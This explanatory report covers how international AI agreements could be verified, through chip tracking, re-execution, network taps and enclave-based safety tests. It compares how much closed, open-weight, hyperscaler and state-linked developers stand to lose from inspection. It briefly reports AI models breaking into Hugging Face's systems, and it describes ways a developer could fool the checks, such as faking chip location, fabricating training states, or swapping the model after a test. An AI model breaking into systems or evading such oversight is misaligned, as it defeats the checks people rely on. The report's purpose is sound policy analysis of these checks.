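# How verification exposure differs across closed, open-weight and state-backed AI developers

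## What would be checked, and who would be checked

AI verification means checking that a party follows an agreed rule about artificial intelligence without relying on its word. The idea comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with nuclear agreements directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. An AI treaty could, for instance, limit how large a model a company may train, or require a model to pass certain tests before millions of people use it. A government that accepted such rules would want evidence that its rivals were following them too, so someone would have to inspect the companies that build the models.

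Most proposals begin with the chips. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. To produce the weights, a leading developer runs thousands of specialised AI chips for months, which takes buildings, cooling and a great deal of power. Electricity would be a poor thing to monitor because it has so many other uses, and so would code and data, because they take up almost no space. For these reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, bases its whole scheme on accounting for what AI chips do.

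### Where politics stands at the end of 2026

No treaty that provides for AI inspections is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation, and that the approaches the European Union, the United States and Britain had tried all relied on developers' self-reported computing figures. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

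Some of the pressure for firmer checks comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the laboratories want someone who can confirm that a slowdown is real and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Those rules might still burden some companies more than others.

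The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, but nothing announced so far lets either side check what the other reports. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen, and Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

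Researchers are only somewhat further along than diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, sorts possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It adds that arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry. Most claims about AI inspections therefore rest on proposals and a few pilots, and the nearest precedent is arms control.

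### Provers, verifiers and declarations

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party that shows it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. The prover can be a company or a government that binds the companies on its territory. The verifier can be a rival government or an international body. Under a treaty, a company would probably answer to its own government, which would in turn answer to the other side.

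*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete system, makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. It assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules, and that the verifier colludes in the same way to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they run on them, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips. An organisation could cheat in four ways. It could describe a workload falsely, passing off a training run as a weather simulation. It could describe the workload honestly and hope that nobody notices the breach. It could run an unreported workload on declared chips, or it could keep an entire data centre undeclared. A rational cheat would choose the way least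 likely to be discovered, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest part, and even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if an undeclared one stayed hidden.

Declarations of ownership are much less sensitive than declarations of use. A list of data centres does not help a competitor much, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A declaration of use would contain the weights, the training and usage data, and the code. Baker and colleagues want that material to go into secured machines that release little more than a verdict.

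Small-scale work escapes these checks, partly by design, to avoid putting inspectors in every university server room. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the American model Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, the standard high-end chip of 2023. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A ban on certain research would therefore need closer access to people and code than a limit on giant training runs.

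### Four claims a treaty might require

Any limit on computing depends on knowing where the AI chips are. In the simple method, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that no declared chip leaves unseen. A more elaborate method, which spares the owner a visit, has the chip exchange signals with servers in several places and uses the response times to estimate its location. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

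New chips are fairly easy to follow, because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Chips already sold are harder to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

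The second claim concerns the size of a training run. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would limit training in the same unit. The total is a product of four numbers:

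FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually reached

Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaching 40 per cent of it in practice, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The prover lists what its chips did, and the verifier tests the list and works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. In a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, a 3 per cent error in the prover's list would be enough to hide a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a little over three months. Power meters and similar sensors on the outside of the machines are imprecise, and Baker and colleagues accept that they suit agreements in which a small fraction of undeclared computing does no great harm.

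Re-execution tests whether the entries in the list are true. The prover supplies its code, its data and saved states of the model from various points in the training. The verifier reruns a randomly chosen stretch of the training and checks whether the result roughly matches the declared one. Because the code, data and saved states are the most valuable material a laboratory has, the work would take place in a mutually trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have vetted. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, and the prover controls everything that leaves the building, so it can bring in a great deal of data while letting out little more than a pass or fail. However, a prover may be able to fabricate saved states for a run that never happened, and researchers are still working on tests for such forgeries.

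A treaty might also require safety tests before release. The verifier would then need to know which model the examiners tested, because a developer could submit a safe model and sell a different one. The proposed remedy uses Confidential Computing, a security feature in the chip that lets an approved program process encrypted data from two parties without revealing either party's data to the other. The examiner can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions, and the chip signs a certificate of what ran. The verifier can then compare the tested weights with the weights in service.

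The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has already used this hardware security feature in a pilot of confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. It is doubtful that the feature would withstand an attack by a hostile state, since Baker and colleagues document several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets broke the hardware security of leading companies. Scher and Thiergart raise another problem that better chips would not solve: the science of evaluation is young, so a verifier might be certain that the right model passed a test and still learn little about the model.

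The last claim is about deployment, meaning which models a company runs and for what. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo gives the example of a claim that a given set of chips does only inference, which means it runs a finished model and trains nothing. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in verification, but its example is useful because a verifier could check the claim in two different ways.

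One way to check what the prover declared is a network tap, a device that records data passing between AI chips, or in and out of their data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that connects the cluster with the outside world. The tap computes a hash of each piece of traffic, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the plain data. The verifier then picks some hashes at random, and the prover must send the matching data to a secure facility, where machines check it against the hash and the rules. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent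 chance of catching one, however much traffic there was. The design makes it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret workload, though it does not directly stop the workload from running. Taps between the chips would record more, but the strongest versions require a redesign of proprietary hardware.

The other way is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. An inspector would need to see the wiring but not the code.

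Staff interviews and whistleblowers can support any of the four claims, because people know what they worked on. The methods differ a good deal in what they touch along the way:

| Method | Claims it helps to check | Raw information it touches |
|---|---|---|
| On-site chip counts | Location | Chip numbers and identities, layout of the site |
| Re-execution in a mutually trusted cluster | Training size, model identity | Code, training data, weights at several stages |
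| Power meters and similar sensors | Training size | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic signals |
| Network taps | Training size, deployment | Customers' prompts and answers; between chips, the model's internal calculations |
| Security features in chips | All four | Code, weights and data inside the chip; for location, only signal timing |
| Staff interviews | All four | Whatever employees know and may discuss |
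| Whistleblower programmes | All four | Whatever an employee decides to report |

The table lists what each method handles on the prover's premises or inside a secured machine. The verifier may receive far less, such as a hash, a score, or a yes-or-no answer.

### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an entire agreement alone. One layer consists of security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, with one relying on network taps and the other combining sensors such as power meters with re-execution. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Some layers also make others harder to defeat. For example, a state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might inform on it.

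The layers that depend on people are the closest to being ready for use, and they have legal precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, as Scher notes. How well these layers would work against a determined state is unclear. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. That many people would be hard to keep quiet, but a violator could restrict the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team. That team may also need fewer members than it once did, since by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase, as Nolan reports.

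In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected a capable prover to get around both technical layers, the chip features and the separate devices, until research had advanced substantially. Flawed chip security is the worse problem because most of it can't be repaired after manufacture, while taps and sensors can be added to existing machines. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip-level controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely enough.

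Companies have begun to build and test some of this equipment. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their tap in a few months. These are single racks and prototypes, still far from a system that works across a data centre with 100,000 chips.

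An Oxford report of 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, nonetheless concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This conclusion is easier to reconcile with the poor state of the hardware given Scher and Thiergart's main point, that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. For example, inspectors can count chips on site if the chips cannot prove their own location. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and three include re-running declared workloads.

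The substitution requires the prover to let people from the other side into the building. This may raise its verification exposure, meaning everything a developer can expect to lose through the checks, from leaked secrets to interrupted work. A regime that starts soon would probably start with more human access than one that waits for better devices.

### Four kinds of developer, and firms that are several at once

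How much a developer stands to lose depends on what it does. A closed developer keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model. An open-weight developer publishes its weights, usually without the training data or the full training recipe (the methods, settings, data mixture and order of steps). A hyperscaler owns very large data centres and rents computing power to others, sometimes while training its own models. A state-linked developer is one that a government owns, funds, directs or relies on for military or intelligence work.

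Few of the large firms fit a single label. OpenAI keeps the weights of its GPT-6 models secret but has published those of gpt-oss. Google, which is also a hyperscaler, keeps the weights of Gemini secret and has published those of Gemma 4. In 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with both companies, each worth up to $200 million, which brings at least that part of their work under the fourth label. Amazon, primarily a hyperscaler, released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Alibaba rents out computing power in China and elsewhere and has published many of its Qwen models.

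So the labels describe activities better than companies. When a verifier checks the training of Gemini, Google is a prover with its own secrets to protect. When the verifier checks a customer's job in a Google data centre, Google owns the chips but someone else owns the code. Baker and colleagues propose that both the owners and the users of computing power make declarations, and they recognise that a breach would raise the question of which one to blame. They suggest a duty to report, under which a cloud provider that could reasonably have noticed a violation but kept silent would itself come under suspicion.

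The state-linked label can be applied the most broadly. Scher and Thiergart expect the major AI projects of the future to involve states, and the working draft of a complete system treats every domestic company as a potential accomplice of its government. That assumption is sensible for an engineer designing a tap, but it is too broad for comparing what developers stand to lose, since it would put a start-up with no government customers in the same class as a weapons laboratory. The label is more useful for the specific models, contracts and buildings in which a government is involved.

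## What verification exposure consists of

A developer's verification exposure is how much more it expects to lose if someone checks it than if no one does. This excludes the secrets and money that developers already lose in ways unrelated to inspection.

Verification exposure covers only the losses that come from checking a developer's compliance. It excludes voluntary disclosure, such as a company publishing a paper about a new training method, even if rivals learn from it. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise distinguishes verification from confidence-building measures, such as the exchanges of information under the Biological Weapons Convention, though these can support verification. Exposure also excludes the cost of obeying the rule itself. If a treaty caps training runs and a company has to cancel a larger model, an honest company would give up that revenue even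 if nobody ever checked, so only the cost of proving the cancellation counts. Theft counts if hackers get in through a badly built network tap that the treaty required, but not if they get in through a weakness in the company's own cybersecurity.

Baker and colleagues define a leak as any unauthorised access, and they count narrow access for verification as authorised. Exposure has to include authorised access too, because a developer loses just as much when a rival's inspector reads its training recipe with permission as without it.

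### A formula for comparing developers

The parts of exposure can go into one formula. It is a device for comparing developers, not a published model, and nobody has measured its inputs for a real company:

E = Σ p(1 − k)V + A + O + L

The sum runs over the developer's secrets. For each secret, p is the chance that a check reveals it to a particular recipient, and k is the share of it the recipient already knows. V is what the developer would lose if a recipient who knew none of the secret learned all of it, so (1 − k)V is the loss if this recipient learns the rest. A is the cost of access, such as escorts for inspectors or a share of the mutually trusted cluster. O is the cost of disturbed operations, for example when a training run stops while someone installs a tap. L stands for the expected legal consequences of what the verifier sees.

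If a check has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a training recipe worth $1 billion to its owner, and the rival who would learn it already knows half of it, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million. If the rival already knows all of it (k = 1), the expected loss is zero, however likely the check is to reveal it.

The costs of access and disruption can easily be as large as the expected loss from a leak. A data centre with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each contains $3 billion of hardware. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million, so five idle days cost as much as the expected leak in the example.

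L includes the side effects of a check. For example, an inspector who samples training data to confirm the size of a run might find pirated books, and the publishers could sue. L also includes penalties for breaking the treaty itself, but it would be odd to call those an unfair burden, since the check is meant to catch violators. A fair comparison should therefore assume that every developer complies with the treaty.

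The formula simplifies a good deal. The last missing step of a recipe may be worth more than all the others together, so k has to measure a share of the value rather than of the pages. The formula also treats a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $20 million, but it is worse for a start-up that the larger loss would bankrupt. V is the hardest number to estimate. A company might value a commercial secret by asking what a competitor would pay for it, but a military secret has no market price.

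### The trade-off between transparency and security

A verifier can't simply pick the checks with the lowest p, because checks that reveal less usually provide weaker evidence. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a theory on this tradeoff to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races leave both sides poorer.

In their model, one state might secretly build weapons, and another can respond with war or with weapons of its own. Under a deal, the first state promises not to arm in return for a better political settlement. It can also open itself to monitoring, which makes the other state more likely to notice cheating. The "transparency requirement" is that detection must be likely enough to deter cheating. But monitoring also reveals weaknesses, and the "security requirement" is that it must not reveal so many that the monitoring state would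 rather attack or build weapons than keep the deal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deterring cheating requires at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, but any monitoring that achieves more than 40 per cent would make an attack tempting. Then no level of monitoring works, and the two states miss a deal both would prefer.

In the model, states would always reach a deal if monitoring revealed whether the other side was arming and nothing else of military use. This holds however strong the temptation to cheat, even if monitoring is imperfect. Fear that the other side will cheat is therefore not enough to prevent an agreement, because more monitoring can always resolve it. The obstacle is that the monitored state can't trust the other side with what monitoring reveals.

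Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, they explain that the office that had concealed the programmes was also in charge of Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Inspectors who meet resistance at an AI laboratory could make the same mistake, since a developer with high exposure would resist whether or not it had broken a rule.

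The secret can also be a weakness. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. An AI company might similarly want to hide that work on its next model is going badly.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how better design can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but found it could not accept them itself because they would have given Soviet inspectors access to its stealth technology and industrial processes. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same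 at a plant in Utah.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that watching trucks was not enough, because the banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25. The Americans therefore devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing the design of the permitted missiles. In the formula, the sensor lowered p for the permitted missiles' secrets. The arrangement gave less assurance than unlimited inspections would have. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but that the assurance was enough for a deal.

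By their count, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but these are only a handful of cases, and politics plainly matters too. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about an adversary's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can open the way to agreements. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since each superpower had both the incentive and the ability to demand strict checks on the other. They chose the weights themselves, so the broad ranking is more informative than the exact numbers.

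Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of running inspections because it is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race or a war. That assumption is reasonable for states but does not carry over well to AI companies. A company pays A and O out of its own budget, while everyone shares the benefit of a calmer rivalry. A deal can therefore leave both governments better off but the inspected company worse off.

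AI may also make p harder to predict. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs and let each other monitor them. Daley argues that better AI tools would help the verifier detect violations but also infer other things from the same evidence. If he is right, p could change after the inspection, because logs that look harmless now could become revealing once the verifier has a stronger model to analyse them.

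### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so a limit on drones would need closer inspection. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector can learn about things the agreement does not cover.

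Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Several changed character over time, which gave 29 cases in all:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 cases, such as long-range missiles from 1970) | Agreement possible if inspections are limited or unnecessary (16 cases, such as warships and aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, but states may tolerate them (6 cases, such as nuclear technology) | "Dead zone": checks strong enough to work reveal too much (5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones) |

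A technology can move from one cell to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, and the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still took off from large, well-known sites, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the later agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles and space rockets.

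The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it has no verification protocol, partly because of concerns about commercial secrets. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against such a protocol in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets.

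Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone as well. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in code that outsiders cannot see, and states will not want to reveal code that many of their other systems share. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) similarly objects that AI is a general-purpose capability and does not fit arms control that counts and caps weapons. Integration is increasing, and Help Net Security lists partnerships between OpenAI and the defence company Anduril, between Microsoft and Palantir, and between Meta and Lockheed Martin.

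The forecast may not cover every AI treaty, for two reasons. First, AI was not among the 24 technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, so their forecast for AI is an extrapolation. Second, they are mainly concerned with limits on military uses, whereas a cap on the size of training runs would apply to every run, whatever the model was for. An inspector would have to tell a very large run from other computing, but would not need to know whether the finished model was for civilian or military use. Such a cap reduces the distinguishability problem but does little about integration, because the same code and weights may still serve many products and customers.

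*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, and its conclusions follow roughly this division. It expects workable trade-offs for most of the agreements it examines, but finds detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons extremely hard to verify. It names three factors that decide how severe the trade-off is, and each corresponds to a term in the formula:

- Sensitivity is how much harm the information could do, which is V.
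- Specificity is how closely a check keeps to the question of compliance. A more specific check has a lower p for everything else.
- Unilateral monitoring is what intelligence services can find out without cooperation, which raises k.

*Verification for International AI Governance* focuses on state secrets, on the grounds that methods good enough to reassure armies and spy agencies could probably protect commercial information in most cases. This may be true of the technology, but armies mostly worry about foreign states, while companies also worry about domestic competitors and regulators. A device that keeps secrets from a foreign government will not necessarily keep them from a company's competitors or regulators at home.

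### Three tests of the definition

If a sealed machine examined everything a developer does and showed the verifier only "pass" or "fail", p would be zero for every secret beyond that verdict. The developer would still have some exposure, because it would have to provide access, accept disruption and might face legal consequences if it failed. The verdict would also reveal some information. A rival could learn from a pass on a 10²⁵ FLOP cap that no larger model is on its way, although both sides agreed to share that much when they signed.

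A long series of verdicts can reveal more. If the verifier may choose a new yes-or-no question each time, thirty answers can identify one possibility among a billion, such as the exact value of a setting in the training recipe. A check leaks nothing only if the whole series of answers leaks nothing, so a treaty would have to fix the questions in advance or limit their number.

If a rival's spies have already copied the developer's weights, then for that secret and that rival k is 1, and an inspection can do no further damage. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the same point about a hypothetical state whose secrets foreign intelligence has already collected. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 came close to this in practice. Coe and Vaynman explain that nobody could hide a battleship under construction, so the signatories relied on espionage and press reports and needed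 no inspectors.

But a developer usually does not know what its rivals have stolen, so it will resist the inspection as if the secret were safe, and the rival has no reason to correct it. The inspection might also confirm that the stolen copy is genuine and up to date, which is useful to a spy agency and means k was slightly below 1 after all.

By this formula, a company that has already lost all its secrets through poor security has less to fear from inspectors than one that guarded its secrets well. This correctly describes the effect of the check, but it means that low exposure is not a sign of good conduct.

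In the third test, inspectors from different countries read the same file, which describes an American laboratory's training recipe. If the inspector works for the Chinese government, V includes whatever Chinese laboratories and armed forces could do with the recipe. If the inspector works for the French government, most of the military loss disappears, but the commercial loss may remain because France has its own AI companies. The French government might also already know more of the file's contents if France and the United States share intelligence as allies. So p, k and V each depend on the recipient as well as the secret, and a developer's exposure depends on who inspects it.

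### Who inspects

Past arms control agreements usually relied on inspectors from another party to the agreement. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to classify 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 relied on inspectors from the other party. Of those in multilateral agreements, 53 per cent relied on inspectors from other parties, 26 per cent on a body set up by the treaty, and 21 per cent on an existing outside organisation.

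These figures come from a short research sprint in April 2026, and they describe only the agreements in which states accepted checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains the database, looked at 128 agreements since 1817 and found that 40 per cent of all regulated weapons have no oversight. Still, the bilateral pattern is lopsided enough to be a reasonable guide. If the United States and China made a bilateral treaty and followed precedent, each side's developers would face inspectors from the other government, the one they most want to keep out.

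An international institution could lower V, because a neutral body has no laboratory or army that would benefit from the secret. It might also raise p. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors get access to broader areas, while inspectors from the other party more often look closely at particular items. Institutions also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the other party does.

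The net effect depends on how much the institution passes on to the rival. In the earlier example, the recipe is worth $1 billion and the rival already knows half of it. Suppose the institution's wider access doubles the chance of a leak from 2 to 4 per cent, but only one leaked secret in four reaches the rival. If the institution itself does no harm with what it learns, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $5 million, half as much as with the rival's own inspectors. If every leaked secret reaches the rival, the expected loss is $20 million, and the developer would have been better off with the rival's inspectors.

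Inspections have a mixed record of protecting secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Vaynman and Volpe write that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. The officials also saw an advantage in being inspected, because it would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and so give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. E counts only losses, so it leaves out benefits like this.

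An institution can even be designed to pass on the information it receives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would create a technical body that gives the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Any secret of an American developer that reached this body would therefore also reach the Chinese government.

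Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee laboratories directly in the near term. A developer that answers to its own government has less reason to fear that a foreign rival will get its recipe, so V falls. But that government can fine the developer, prosecute its managers or cancel its contracts over whatever else the inspectors find, which raises L.

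## Closed laboratories: the most to lose from a leak

Closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from models that customers can use but not copy. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls public disclosure today minimal. It contrasts this with 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail, and 2022, when Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its computing power and data.

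A closed laboratory now has five main kinds of secret that an inspection could expose. The table shows whether a verifier must access each one to check the four claims a treaty might require.

| Secret | Chip location | Training size | Tested model is the deployed model | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of released models | No | Only in re-execution, as saved states | Yes, inside a sealed machine | Only to re-run answers |
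| Stronger unreleased models | No | Only in re-execution, as saved states | Only if the rule covers internal use | Only if the rule covers internal use |
| Training recipe | No | Only in re-execution | No | Only with taps between chips |
| Research code | No | Only in re-execution of experiments | No | No |
| Customer conversations | No | Only with network taps | No | Only with network taps |

Training size is the most dangerous claim for a closed laboratory to have verified, at least if the verifier uses re-execution. That method requires access to saved states from training, and one from near the end is almost the finished product. Power meters are less precise but would not require that access.

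Verification also involves research code because experiments use chips too. Fist and colleagues note that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. If a verifier accepted "experiments" as an explanation for all those chip-hours, a developer could hide a very large run among them, so the verifier would have to sample the experiments as well.

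Unreleased models are probably worth more than the ones on sale, because a laboratory can use them to do its research. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview before outsiders did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Some models never go on sale. Nolan reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Such a model would be covered by a cap on training runs but not by a rule about products.

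Customer conversations are at risk of exposure mainly when a verifier checks claims about deployment, and only if it uses network taps. A verifier that instead limited bandwidth between groups of chips would not read any prompts.

### Proving that the tested model is the one on sale

Suppose a treaty requires every new model to pass a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The developer does not want to hand over its weights. The examiner does not want to hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them and because the questions may themselves contain dangerous knowledge. The two sides could proceed as follows:

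1. The developer computes a hash of its weights and gives it to the verifier. The hash would come out differently if even one weight changed, so the developer has now committed itself to one exact model without revealing it.
2. One side uses the chip's Confidential Computing feature to start a secure enclave, whose contents even the owner of the machine cannot read. The chip signs a list of the software it has loaded, using a key that derives from secrets its manufacturer burned into it. Both sides compare the list with the software they agreed on and send nothing if it differs.
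3. The developer sends in the weights and the examiner sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The software hashes the weights and checks that the result matches the hash from step 1.
4. The model answers the questions. The enclave releases a score and a signed statement of which hash it belongs to, then deletes everything and shuts down.
5. After the launch, the verifier picks servers at random from those that answer customers. Their chips sign the hash of the weights they are running, and the verifier compares it with the tested one.

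If 2 per cent of the servers ran a different model, 200 random checks would have a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one of them.

Steps 2 to 4 largely follow a procedure from *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes dedicated devices for the same purpose. These devices could also prove that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

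Step 5 is the least developed. Companies often compress a model before they serve it, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost the same, so the examiner would have to test the compressed version. The weights are also only part of what a customer uses. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model plus components such as safety filters and a user interface, and notes that systems built on the same model can carry very different risks. Unless the hash also covers the filter, a developer could pass the test with it switched on and then sell the same weights without it.

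Laboratories have their own reasons to build part of this. The security company Irregular has published design principles with Anthropic for serving customers from inside enclaves, to protect the weights from theft and customers' data from onlookers. If the servers already worked this way, step 5 would add little.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the middle steps in 2024 with the UK AI Security Institute and staff from Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side put a real secret into the machine. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

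Each side also supplied a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks, and both organisations read and approved it. An Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud then ran the test and sent the result to that researcher alone. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds of machine time.

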